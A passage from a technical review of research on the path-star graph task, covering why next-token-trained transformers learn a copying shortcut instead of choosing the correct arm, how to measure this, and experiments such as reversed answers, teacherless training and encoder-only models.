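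Identical steps also allow a faster method. Suppose one layer links every node to its predecessor. The next layer can join two links to jump back two nodes, and the one after that can jump back four. Going back eight steps then takes four rounds instead of eight. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that parallel solutions like this could break the assumption behind Proposition 3 and make the task tractable. They regard this as a workaround for this puzzle that would not help on a task whose steps all differ. That is a reasonable defence of the general claim, but the proposition still does not strictly apply to the task that supplies most of their evidence.

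The order of the edge list also matters. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, each arm's edges appeared in order from the start outwards, though still mixed in with the edges of the other arms. Models could then learn the task through ordinary next-token training, even though the copying rule was still available and the walk was no shorter. Each edge now came after the one it continued, so a decoder-only model could pass information along an arm with one rule instead of two. So the number of steps is not the only thing that determines whether a model learns the hard token.

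### A graph memorised in the weights

So far, every example has come with a new graph in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one enormous path-star graph for all the examples and never showed it in the prompt, so the model had to memorise it.

The researchers trained the model on a mix of two kinds of example. In the first, the prompt was a node and the target was one of its neighbours. These examples covered every edge of the graph in both directions. In the second, the prompt was the last node of an arm and the target was the full path from the start to that node. These examples covered only 75% of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. The training examples therefore included every edge of the test arms individually, but never as part of a path.

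Both transformers and Mamba models learned to write out the unseen paths. The researchers then removed the loss on every path token except the first, so the path examples trained the models only on the hard token's label. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the models still predicted the hard token on unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy. Guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time.

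This should not have happened according to the reasoning of Proposition 3. All the arms had the same length, so the model had no short ones to learn from first. The test arms did not overlap with the training arms, and the later nodes had no labels. Yet the same kind of model can't choose between two short arms when the graph is in the prompt.

The explanation depends on how the network stores the edges. It represents each node u by an embedding, a list of learned numbers Φ(u). In the usual picture of memory in neural networks, the embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, and a separate matrix W holds the edges. The score for node v as a neighbour of u is

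Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u) Φ(v)ᵀ, summed over all edges (u, v)

This score is high when u and v share an edge and close to zero otherwise. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. It works like a look-up table, so getting from the end of an arm to its first node takes a series of look-ups, and the all-or-nothing problem returns.

In geometric memory, the embeddings encode the graph's structure. In the simplest case, the score for two nodes u and v is the dot product of their embeddings, Φ(u) · Φ(v), which is high for nodes that are near each other in the graph, even if no edge joins them. Suppose a network had memorised the ten-node graph and given 8, 2 and 7 embeddings close to (1, 0, 0), 9, 1 and 3 embeddings close to (0, 1, 0), and 5, 10 and 6 embeddings close to (0, 0, 1). The dot product of 7 with 8 would be about 1, and with 9 or 5 about 0. The model could then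 choose the first node by finding the neighbour of the start that best matches the goal, without walking through the graph step by step.

The trained models show this pattern. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the embedding of each arm's last node with the embeddings of all the arms' first nodes, and the match was closest within the same arm. This held even for arms that had never appeared in a path example. It also held for models trained only on edges, so the pattern does not come from practice at finding paths.

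They also trained a transformer with its embeddings frozen at their random starting values, which forces it to store the edges elsewhere, and it failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, since a network could build a similar geometry in a later layer. Still, it is the most direct test of the explanation, and the result supports it.

How can training on single edges arrange a whole arm? Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied this in a much simpler model that consists only of embeddings. If V is the matrix with one embedding per row, each step of gradient descent changes it by

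ΔV = η C V

where η is the learning rate and C is a matrix that depends on the edges and on the model's current predictions. Through C, each node's embedding picks up a little of its neighbours' embeddings. After two steps it also contains traces of the neighbours' neighbours, and after many steps information has travelled along the whole arm. In this simple model, training also gradually filters out patterns that vary sharply from node to node and keeps those that reflect the large-scale shape of the graph.

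It is still unknown why a deep network would do the same, as the paper's title states. On small graphs with a wide network, a look-up table can form in two steps of gradient descent, whereas the geometry takes about a hundred. The geometry also doesn't store the edges of a path-star graph more compactly than the table does. It appears even without weight decay or dropout, two common methods of discouraging memorisation.

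On the large graphs, the models could write paths from the start to the goal only if they had seen the edges in both directions during training. When they learned all the edges first and the paths afterwards, their accuracy on unseen arms rose to a high peak and then quickly collapsed. Models also did better than chance on a harder graph, in which every arm keeps splitting in two, though the task was much harder when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths. All of these results come from small or mid-sized models on artificial graphs.

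The result undermines the broad claim that a decision several steps deep can't be learned from its own label. The model did have help from the edge examples, which label each individual look-up but never a chain of them. That help was not sufficient by itself, since the model with frozen embeddings had the same examples and still failed.

This is consistent with the failure on in-context graphs, where the node numbers change with every example. Node 7 may be on the same arm as node 8 in one graph and node 31 in the next, so no fixed embedding of 7 can encode its arm. The model would have to work out the arm from the edge list each time, and it does not learn to do that search.

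### A theorem about learning to search

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that gradient-based training can teach a transformer to search graphs it has never seen. They checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The theorem concerns a different kind of training signal, so it doesn't solve the problem of the hard token.

The model learns depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, backs up to the last node with an untried branch, and tries that branch next. The training text contains the search itself, including the wrong turns. On the ten-node graph, one such text would be

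```
4 9 1 3 1 9 4 8 2 7
```

Here the search tries the arm that starts with 9, reaches its end at 3, returns to 4 and then finds the goal. Every move has its own label, which depends only on the edges and on what the search has visited so far. The first move after 4 isn't a hard decision, because Ma and Sojoudi count any unvisited neighbour as correct. The model doesn't have to compute which arm contains the goal before it picks one.

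The theorem covers a two-layer transformer with most parts fixed in advance. The first layer copies information from each token to the next. The second has one attention head for moving forward and one for backing up, and training adjusts only where these heads attend. All the training examples use the same graph shape and cover every permutation of the node names. The parameters start at specially chosen small values, and training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

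Under these conditions, the symmetry of the data reduces four parameter matrices to eight numbers, and Ma and Sojoudi could track how each one changes. The signal for moving forward grows like 2 log t, where t is the training time, and the signal for backing up grows like log t. The model therefore comes to prefer an unvisited node if there is one and backs up otherwise. Its worst-case loss, over all directed graphs with N nodes and all valid searches on them, is at most a constant times t^(−(N−1)/N), so it goes to zero. In an experiment with 16-node graphs, the model learned from the one training shape and eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

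Ma and Sojoudi also proved that deeper transformers can look ahead. For any k of at least 3, some k-layer transformer can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within 2^(k−3) further steps. On a path-star graph whose arms have ten nodes, the first node after the start is eight steps from the goal, so six layers are enough to pick the right arm on the first move. That network uses attention in both directions, unlike a decoder-only model, and the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. The theorem about learning covers the two-layer model, which does not look ahead.

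## Measuring the shortcut in a trained model

A model that picks an arm at random and then follows it perfectly still gets most tokens right, so its average loss and accuracy can look fairly good. To see the failure, you have to score the choice at the start node separately from the rest of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan defined four scores for this, and Frydenlund tracked a fifth, the accuracy at each position, during training. All five scores have to be computed on held-out graphs, because a model can memorise the answers to its training graphs.

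In the formulas below, x is the prompt, r₁ the start node, r₂ the hard token and rₗ the goal. A hat marks a token the model generates, so r̂₂ is the node it generates right after r₁.

### Loss and accuracy at each position

Feed the model the correct earlier tokens, as in training, and score every position separately over the held-out examples:

Lᵢ = average of −ln Pθ(rᵢ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ = share of examples in which rᵢ gets the highest probability

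With natural logarithms, the loss is in units called nats. Now take a pure cheater, a model that copies the start node, gives each of the start's d neighbours a probability of 1/d, and then follows edges without error. Its loss is ln d on the hard token and zero everywhere else. Averaged over the l tokens of the answer, this gives

mean loss = ln d / l

mean token accuracy = (l − 1 + 1/d) / l

| Score of a pure cheater | G(5, 5) | G(2, 20) |
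|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (nats) | ln 5 / 5 = 0.32 | ln 2 / 20 = 0.035 |
| Mean token accuracy | 4.2 / 5 = 84% | 19.5 / 20 = 97.5% |
| Accuracy on the hard token | 20% | 50% |
| Whole-path accuracy | 20% | 50% |

On G(2, 20), a model that uses the copying shortcut gets 97.5% of tokens right and reaches the goal half the time. Doubling the length of the arms would raise its token accuracy to 98.75% without improving its choice of arm.

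Accuracy at each position shows the problem. In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund trained five models on each of eight graph sizes. In 39 of the 40 runs, accuracy was 1/d on the hard token and 100% on the next two nodes. The remaining run, on a graph with five arms of seven nodes, scored 4% at all three positions. A model would get 4% by guessing among the 25 nodes that are neither the start nor the end of an arm, so this model had not learned even the copying rule.

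Tracking the scores during training also shows what a model learns first. Bachmann and Nagarajan only inferred that models learn the easy tokens first, but Frydenlund observed it on graphs with three arms of five nodes. The models learned the start node first, then the goal, then the nodes in between. Held-out accuracy on the hard token stayed at one third.

When we don't know which token is hard, a token with high loss followed by tokens with almost none is a good candidate. But its loss may be high only because several continuations are acceptable, as with a character's name in a story. On the path-star task, the prompt determines the whole answer, so any remaining loss means the model hasn't fully learned to predict it.

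### Whole-answer accuracy in free generation

Next, let the model write the complete answer from the prompt alone and count only exact matches:

A_free = P(r̂ = r)

If the model always outputs its most probable token, its whole-path accuracy is the same whether it generates the path on its own or is given the correct earlier tokens at each position. Its input is the same in both cases until its first mistake, after which the path counts as wrong either way. Frydenlund scored models both ways and got the same whole-path accuracy. Token accuracy is lower when the model generates on its own, because a model that uses the shortcut and starts down the wrong arm gets all the later nodes wrong too. On G(5, 5), it drops from 84% to 36%.

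Scoring with revealed tokens is unreliable when the model writes a scratchpad before its answer. In Frydenlund's scratchpad experiment, the models that could not pair first and last nodes all wrote the right path when given the correct scratchpad, because it showed which first node belonged to the goal.

Whole-path accuracy also isn't enough to identify the cause of a failure. Suppose a model makes independent errors on 2.5% of tokens, the same average error rate as the cheater on G(2, 20). It gets 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, of the paths right. That isn't far from the cheater's 50%, although the two models fail for different reasons.

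### Accuracy on the hard token

The next score isolates the choice of arm:

A_hard = P(r̂₂ = r₂)

Since models copy the start node reliably, this score is practically the same as A₂ above. The right baseline for it is 1/d, not zero or the average over all tokens. With 10,000 held-out graphs and five arms, the standard error at chance is 0.4 percentage points, so even a slight ability to choose the correct arm would be visible. Bachmann and Nagarajan found scores close to 1/d on graphs with 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms of five nodes.

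It also helps to record how often r̂₂ is any neighbour of the start node. A model that guesses among the neighbours has learned to use that node's edges, but one that often outputs some other node has a more basic problem, and its accuracy can fall below 1/d.

### The cheating test

A low score on the hard token doesn't show how the model predicts the later ones. To find out, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen neighbour v of the start into the answer and let the model continue:

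A_cheat = P(r̂₃ … r̂ₗ = the rest of v's arm), given x, r₁ and v

In the ten-node graph from earlier, the goal is 7 and the correct path is 4 8 2 7. Suppose the tester starts the answer with "4 9". A model that copies from edge to edge continues with 1 and 3, ending at the wrong node. A model that works out each position from the prompt could continue with 2 and 7, even though no edge connects 9 to 2.

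A third possible answer is 1 followed by 7. Models often learn to predict the last token by copying the goal from the prompt, which here conflicts with following the edge from 1 to 3. An exact-match score would count this answer as a failure of the copying rule, although the model used the rule for the middle node. Scoring each node separately avoids this mistake.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's formula draws v from all the neighbours, including the correct one. On a graph with two arms, v is therefore the correct node in half the trials, and a model that could only follow the correct arm would score 50%. Excluding the correct neighbour is cleaner because every trial then tests a wrong arm.

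A high score on the cheating test shows that the model has learned the copying rule, but the model may also have learned to choose the right arm. Frydenlund trained models on the easier version of the task, with each arm's edges in order, and found signs that those that had learned to choose the right arm still copied the later nodes. Their accuracy on those nodes stayed the same while they learned the hard token. A high score therefore indicates the failure only if accuracy on the hard token is also near 1/d.

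### The compounding-error test

The last test supplies the correct first node and lets the model write the rest:

A_cont = P(r̂₃ … r̂ₗ = r₃ … rₗ), given x, r₁ and r₂

Only compounding errors make this score fall as the arms get longer. A_free should be close to A_hard × A_cont, which is a useful check on the evaluation code.

Bachmann and Nagarajan ran this test on a small transformer with arms of up to 40 nodes, and arm length barely affected its accuracy. On G(2, 40) they also measured the probability that the model had made no mistakes up to each position. This probability fell exponentially, as the theory of compounding errors predicts, but so slowly that it was still very high at the end of the arm.

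### The 2024 results

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested GPT-2 Large and two 12-layer models trained from scratch, a Mamba and a small transformer called GPT-Mini. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly, if it could. This usually took GPT-2 Large about 10 passes through the data. They trained the smaller models for up to 500 passes to allow for grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples.

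| Held-out score (%) | G(2, 5) | G(2, 20) | G(5, 5) | G(10, 5) | G(20, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Whole path, GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Whole path, GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Whole path, Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Cheating test, GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Cheating test, GPT-2 Large | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
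| Cheating test, Mamba | 97.6 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 95.9 | 0.0 |

On the first four graphs, whole-path accuracy is near chance and the cheating score is between 95.9% and 100%. The draw sometimes picks the correct neighbour, but that can't explain such high scores. Mamba scored 97.6% on G(2, 5), where half the trials used the right arm. Even if it followed the right arm every time, it must have followed the wrong arm in at least 95.2% of the trials that used it. The same calculation gives more than 95% for every other combination of model and graph in these four columns.

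Compounding errors don't explain these numbers either. If they alone produced GPT-2 Large's 49.2% accuracy on G(2, 20), the model would have an error rate of about 3.7% on each of the 19 nodes after the start. Given the correct first node, it would finish the arm only 51% of the time. Its cheating score of 99.7% implies that it finished the correct arm at least 99.4% of the time.

On G(20, 5), however, GPT-Mini and Mamba scored zero on both tests. The prompt for this graph lists 80 edges, and Bachmann and Nagarajan report that the models struggled even to fit the training data. A model that had learned to copy would have scored about 5% on the whole path and close to 100% on the cheating test. The zeros therefore show that the models had not learned to follow edges in such a large graph, and are not evidence of the Clever Hans cheat.

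The two scores for GPT-2 Large on this graph are hard to reconcile. If the model chose the correct first node about 5% of the time, a whole-path accuracy of 3.5% means it finished the arm in about 70% of those cases. The cheating test also supplies the correct node in 5% of trials, so the model should have scored at least 3.5% on it even if it never followed a wrong arm, yet the reported score is 0.0%. The two scores might come from different training runs, but the paper doesn't say so. The evidence for copying therefore comes from the other four graphs.

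Others have reproduced the main result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found whole-path accuracy at chance on graphs of several sizes, and none of Frydenlund's 44 runs with small transformers succeeded (11 runs for each number of arms from two to five).

### Misleading results

Training accuracy is the easiest number to misread, because a model can reach 100% by memorising first nodes. A larger dataset and reshuffled edges don't necessarily prevent this memorisation. Frydenlund used 2 million training examples and reordered the edges of each graph on every pass. In all 44 runs, the training loss kept falling after the held-out loss had stopped falling with it.

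Memorisation can also push the held-out loss above ln d. Suppose a model on a five-arm graph gives one neighbour a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each, but its favourite has nothing to do with the goal. It is right a fifth of the time, and its expected loss on the hard token is

−(1/5) ln 0.9 − (4/5) ln 0.025 = 2.97

An even guess has a loss of only ln 5, or 1.61. Both models have an accuracy of 20%, so the higher loss comes from misplaced confidence rather than a worse choice of arm. An even guess is the best a model can do without information about the goal. A held-out loss reliably below ln d on the hard token is therefore evidence that the model has learned something about the choice, though a model with a loss above ln d may still have learned something.

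A single training run can be misleading whether it succeeds or fails. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together in one block, which makes the task much easier, only 1 of 11 runs on four-arm graphs succeeded. The other ten stayed at chance, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

A later disagreement may have the same cause. Hu and colleagues reported that training with a random node of the arm in place of the goal did not help, but it worked for Frydenlund. In the original setup, only 3 of Frydenlund's 20 runs learned the task. This rose to 16 of 20 with new graphs throughout training, the query before the edge list and no spare node numbers. If each run has a 15% chance of success, five runs will all fail 44% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 19 runs.

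Unsuitable training settings can also leave a model at chance, and when no model learns the task, researchers can't tell from the results which settings to change. Frydenlund therefore chose the settings on the version with each arm's edges in order, which models could learn, before testing the standard version.

Finally, a run may have stopped too early. Frydenlund counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of paths right, and separately recorded whether it beat chance by more than 10 percentage points. With edges in order and two arms of 12 nodes, none of the five runs succeeded, but four beat chance by that margin. The success rate alone would not have distinguished those four from runs that never learned to choose.

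### What the patterns indicate

| Result on held-out graphs | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Hard token and whole path near 1/d; model follows wrong arms to the end; near 100% once it has the correct first node | The model has learned the copying rule but not the choice of arm |
| Hard token and whole path near 100%; model still follows wrong arms to the end | The model has learned the task and uses copying for the later nodes |
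| Hard token and whole path near 100%; model returns to the correct arm after a wrong first node | The model has learned the task and uses the goal for the later nodes too |
| Hard token near 100%; whole path falls as arms get longer, even with the correct first node supplied | Compounding errors |
| Hard token near 1/d; whole path well below 1/d and falling as arms get longer | The model guesses the arm and also makes mistakes along it |
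| Near zero on the whole path, the cheating test and the compounding-error test | The model has not learned to follow edges, so the result says nothing about the shortcut |
| Hard token near 100% on training graphs but near 1/d on new ones, with a held-out loss above ln d | The model has memorised the first nodes and is overconfident on new graphs |
| Hard token clearly above 1/d but below 95% | The model has partly learned the choice and may need more training |
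| Near 100% with a correct scratchpad supplied, but low when the model writes its own | The model fails in the scratchpad, and the supplied one gives away the choice |
| Some seeds succeed and others stay near 1/d | The model can learn the task in this setup, but not reliably |

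## Testing whether the shortcut is the cause

A model that copies the later nodes might guess the arm for reasons unrelated to the copying. It might be too small to trace an arm, or have too few training examples. It might memorise the training graphs, or be unable to piece an arm together from a shuffled list of edges. Any of these problems could produce the same test scores. To tell them apart, researchers changed parts of the setup and trained the models again.

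### Reversing the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the graphs, the models and teacher forcing, but wrote every answer from the goal back to the start, so the answer for the ten-node graph became 7 2 8 4. GPT-2 Large then scored at least 99.6% on all five graph sizes. GPT-Mini and Mamba scored between 96.2% and 100% on four of them but zero on G(20, 5), as they had with the answer in its normal order. Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer on graphs with two to five arms, and all 44 runs learned the reversed task.

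These results rule out several mundane explanations. The models can read the edge list and find an edge from its second node, and 200,000 examples are enough to learn this. GPT-2 Large can also handle a prompt with 80 edges, so the size of the graph doesn't explain its 3.5% accuracy on the normal version of G(20, 5).

Bachmann and Nagarajan go further and conclude that the models can represent and learn the right-to-left solution. The experiment shows this only for one step at a time. Reversing the answer keeps the copying rule and makes it the correct solution, so the model never has to chain several look-ups before it writes a token. In the normal order, it has to chain 18 look-ups to find the hard token on an arm of 20 nodes.

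### Hiding the answer during training

To remove the copying rule itself, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed answer tokens with a dummy token, written $. This is teacherless training, which they adapted from a method that Monea, Joulin and Grave proposed in 2023 for generating text faster. Training maximises the average of

log Pθ(r₁ | x) + log Pθ(r₂ | x, $) + … + log Pθ(rₗ | x, $, …, $)

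where the last term has l − 1 dummies. The targets are the same as before. To predict the 2 in the ten-node graph, the model sees the prompt and two dummies but no 8, so it has nothing to copy from. At test time it receives dummies again and predicts every node without seeing its own earlier output.

Teacherless training gives the model almost the same information for predicting the hard token, 8, as normal training does. In normal training, the model predicts the 8 from the prompt and the start node, 4, which is already in the prompt. Teacherless training replaces that 4 with a dummy token. If the model gets better at predicting the 8, the improvement must come from what it learned from the labels of the other nodes.

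Here is the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on held-out graphs under each kind of training:

| Training (accuracy in %) | G(2, 5) | G(2, 20) | G(5, 5) | G(10, 5) | G(20, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Hard token only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed answer | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The teacherless model also scored 98.8% on G(2, 10). GPT-2 Large learned to choose the arm on four graph sizes when it had the later labels and nothing to copy, but it stayed at chance when the later labels were removed too. This is the best evidence for the original diagnosis, because it shows that the later labels can teach the model to choose an arm as long as it can't fit them by copying.

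The successes also count against two other explanations. The first is that a decoder of this size can't represent the search, but it evidently can, since the trained network carries it out. The second is that left-to-right training can't teach some tokens because crucial information only comes later in the text, as Du, Mei and Eisner had suggested in 2023. The teacherless model learned the hard token, which looks like one of these, even though the rest of the path still came after it.

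Bachmann and Nagarajan think that the teacherless model works backwards from the goal, which would explain why it learned the nodes near the goal first on G(5, 5). Because attention can't look ahead, the position that outputs the 8 can't use anything computed at the next position about the 2. The network therefore has to complete the whole search internally before it outputs the hard token. The evidence that the search runs backwards is indirect, since it comes from accuracy curves and not from inspecting the network.

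Teacherless training succeeded for only five of the 18 combinations of model and graph. Four of these used GPT-2 Large, and the fifth was GPT-Mini on G(2, 5), at 99.9%. The rest scored 0.0%, including Mamba on every graph. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, in most cases the model couldn't even fit the training data.

A teacherless model can score zero on a two-arm graph, even though picking an arm at random and following it would succeed half the time. The model can't use that strategy because its first choice is never fed back as input. If it can't identify the correct arm, it has to guess separately at each position. On G(2, 20), even a model that could work out every node's distance from the start would have to choose between two nodes at 18 positions, and would get them all right about once in 262,144 attempts.

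These failures are weak evidence either way. If a model learns nothing once the copying rule is removed, we can't tell whether the rule had kept it from learning the decision. There is good evidence that Mamba copies and guesses, but none that it would choose correctly if it couldn't copy. It is also unclear why GPT-2 Large did so much better than the other two models, since it is both three times as deep and the only one that was pretrained.

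### A test on addition

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried teacherless training on sums of two three-digit numbers. They trained a small transformer like GPT-Mini with the answer's digits in the normal order, with the digits reversed, and with dummies in place of the revealed digits (teacherless training). The model learned fastest with reversed digits, slightly more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest with the normal order.

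They take this as a hint that some kind of Clever Hans cheat also occurs in addition, but the cheat is harder to identify there. On a path-star graph, a revealed node determines the next one. In a sum, a revealed digit only makes some values of the next digit more likely. For example, if two random single-digit numbers have a sum whose tens digit is 1, the units digit is 2.7 on average and can't be 9. If the tens digit is 0, the units digit is 6 on average. A model could use this cue to lower its loss, but it would still need the original numbers to get the digit right.

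The experiment only compared how quickly test accuracy rose in the three formats. Nobody showed that the normally trained model relied on the leading digits, so teacherless training may have helped for another reason.

### Overfitting

Frydenlund suspected that other features of the task made it hard, starting with the enormous number of possible puzzles. If the node numbers come from a pool of N, the number of ways to choose the nodes and the goal is

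N! / (N − d(l − 1) − 1)! × d

For two arms of five nodes and a pool of 100, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. A training set of a few million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit the hard token through coincidences, such as which other numbers appear in a graph whose goal is 7.

To counter this, Frydenlund added "structured samples", which are copies of a training graph with a different goal. The ten-node graph would appear in the same batch with goal 7 (answer 4 8 2 7) and with goal 3 (answer 4 9 1 3). A coincidence that depends only on the graph can't explain both answers. On graphs with three to five arms, adding these samples stopped decoder-only models from overfitting in all 33 runs, but none of them learned the task.

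The later experiments with fresh graphs are an even stronger test. Frydenlund used only as many node numbers as the graph had nodes, so two arms of five nodes allow 9! × 2 = 725,760 combinations. Over 100 million examples, each combination would appear about 138 times on average, usually with its edges in a different order. The models still chose between the two arms at random, so overfitting can't be the main cause of the failure.

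But overfitting can prevent a model from learning a version of the task it could otherwise learn. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together in one block, structured samples raised the number of successful runs on four-arm graphs from 1 of 11 to 10 of 11.

It can also distort comparisons between methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained several methods on the original kind of dataset, with 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 node numbers. Two of them, including the Belief State Transformer, did worse than in earlier work that generated fresh graphs for every batch. The paper attributes the gap to this difference in the data.

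### The position of the query

When the query comes after the edges, a decoder processes the edges without access to the goal. It also can't determine which node is the start until it has processed several edges that leave the same node.

Frydenlund first tested moving the query to the front in the easier version of the task, where each arm is in one block. With the query at the end, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms, 4 of 11 with three arms, and 1 of 11 with each of four and five arms. With the query at the front, all 44 runs succeeded. But when the edges were fully shuffled, moving the query made no difference, and all 44 runs failed. The query's position therefore adds to the difficulty, but moving it to the front does not make the original task learnable.

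### The causal mask and the order of the edges

A decoder's causal mask stops it from looking ahead, which makes a shuffled edge list awkward to follow. To trace the arm 4 8 2 7 forwards, the model needs one rule for when "4 8" comes before "8 2" in the list and another for when it comes after.

Keeping each arm in one block would avoid the problem but allow the model to count back from the goal. Frydenlund therefore kept each arm's edges in sequence and interleaved the arms at random. For the ten-node graph, one such list is

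```
4 9 | 4 8 | 9 1 | 4 5 | 8 2 | 1 3 | 2 7 | 5 10 | 10 6
```

Every edge now comes after the one it continues. A model can label the edge "4 8" with 8, the first node after the start, then pass this label to "8 2" and on to "2 7". At the goal, the model can read the hard token from the label. It still has to link all the edges of the arm, but can do so with a single rule.

With ordinary next-token training, this produced the following numbers of successful runs out of five:

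| Nodes per arm | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

With shuffled edges, none of the 40 runs on arms of five or seven nodes succeeded. Both cases had the same objective and the same revealed answers that make copying possible, so the copying rule does not by itself stop a decoder from learning the hard token.

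Frydenlund concludes that the causal mask accounts for some of the difficulty. The order of the edges may also help the model find the previous edge. If the mask were the whole problem, removing it should have worked at least as well as ordering the edges. Frydenlund had already tried removing it with an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder without a causal mask reads the prompt and a decoder writes the answer. All 44 runs on shuffled edges failed.

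The mask also doesn't make the task impossible to represent, as Frydenlund's RASP program for decoders shows. That program needs the query first and follows the arms one edge at a time, so the number of layers it needs grows in proportion to l. A different program needs only about log l layers, because it doubles the distance it covers at each step, but that program is for encoders, which have no causal mask. (Frydenlund's 2025 paper cites the logarithmic figure in explaining the depth of its decoder-only models, although the decoder program in the 2024 paper does not achieve it.)

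### Encoder models

In a follow-up to the encoder-decoder experiment, Frydenlund added one structured sample per graph, and the model learned the task in 1 of 11 runs on graphs with two arms and 3 of 11 on graphs with three. A second structured sample raised the three-arm result to 5 of 11. These success rates are low, but the edges were shuffled, the decoder used ordinary teacher forcing, and the copying rule was available on every easy token.

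The best results came from encoder-only models, in which every token can attend to every other token in the prompt and answer. Frydenlund trained them by hiding random nodes in the answer and having the model predict them. When a hidden node's neighbours are also hidden, the model can't predict it with a single look-up.

The following table shows how many of 11 runs succeeded for each type of model. Every run used graphs with five-node arms and shuffled edges, with one structured sample per graph.

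| Model | Can it copy during training? | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Yes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate encoders for prompt and answer | Sometimes | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | Sometimes | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | Sometimes | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Encoder-only, more layers, whole answer hidden | No | 11 | 11 | 10 | 7 |

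According to Frydenlund, Saparov and colleagues also had strong results with encoder-only models on path-star graphs in 2025.

Encoder-only models differ from ordinary decoders in both their attention and their training, so their success can't show which difference mattered. The other rows help a little. The model with separate encoders was trained the same way and also had no causal mask, but it did far worse. Hiding the whole answer, which prevents copying completely, worked no better than hiding part of it.

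Frydenlund conjectures that the encoder-only model benefits because the prompt's tokens can attend to the answer's positions. The model could then place the goal at the end of the answer and use it there while processing the graph. The paper does not establish why only this design succeeds consistently.

### What caused the original failure

The copying rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. GPT-2 Large also guesses when the hard token is the only label and there is nothing to copy. Decoders can learn to choose the hard token when the edges are in order, and encoder-decoders sometimes can when the edges are shuffled, even though both can copy the easy tokens.

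The confounds that Frydenlund identified are not complete explanations either. Teacherless GPT-2 Large was trained on the fixed set of 200,000 graphs, with shuffled edges and the query at the end. It also kept the causal mask (Frydenlund corrects the 2024 paper on this point). It still found the right arm out of ten 97.8% of the time.

There is good evidence for a narrower version of the diagnosis. In the original setup, the later labels could have helped GPT-2 Large learn to choose an arm, but it did not learn this because it could fit those labels by copying. For GPT-Mini, the same evidence exists for only one graph size, and for Mamba there is none.

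It is less clear which part of teacherless training caused the improvement. Hiding the answer prevents copying, but it also makes predicting each later label a shorter version of the same search. Frydenlund argues that the shorter searches are responsible, because models can also learn the task when copying is still possible and the shorter searches come from another source, such as partly masked answers, tree-shaped graphs or arms of different lengths. Huang and colleagues found that next-token training begins to learn planning on binary trees designed to prevent copying. This result is compatible with either explanation.

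The two positions are closer than they first appear. If copying does harm by using up labels, as Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, the damage depends on whether the model can learn the intermediate steps from the training data in another way. It can't in the original path-star task, because every arm has the same length and every query names the far end of an arm.

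## Changing the data so that the hard decision is taught in steps

Frydenlund tried several ways of adding easier versions of the hard decision to the path-star data while keeping next-token training. The models were small eight-layer decoders trained from scratch on 100 million fresh examples, with the query first and the edges fully shuffled. Every run on unchanged data had failed in this setup. Each graph size normally had five runs, and success again meant getting more than 95% of test paths right.

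### A shorter version of the same search

Suppose the correct arm is 4 8 2 7 11 12 and the goal is 12. To predict the hard token, 8, a model has to make four look-ups, stepping back from 12 to 11, 7, 2 and then 8.

There are two simple ways to make shorter problems from this arm. One is to hide the revealed nodes and ask for a later node. The other is to name a nearer goal and still ask for the 8.

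| Look-ups needed | Node to predict when the revealed nodes are hidden and the goal is 12 | Goal that makes 8 this easy to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |

Each row needs one more look-up than the row above, so a model that has learned two look-ups has only one more to learn for the next row. With the original data, the model has only the bottom row to learn from, because it can copy the later nodes and the query never names a nearer goal.

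### Hiding some of the revealed nodes

Teacherless training hides the whole answer during training and at test time. Frydenlund hid only part of the answer, and only during training, by replacing some of the revealed nodes with a mask token and some with other random nodes from the graph. The targets stayed the same, and at test time the model generated its answer in the usual way.

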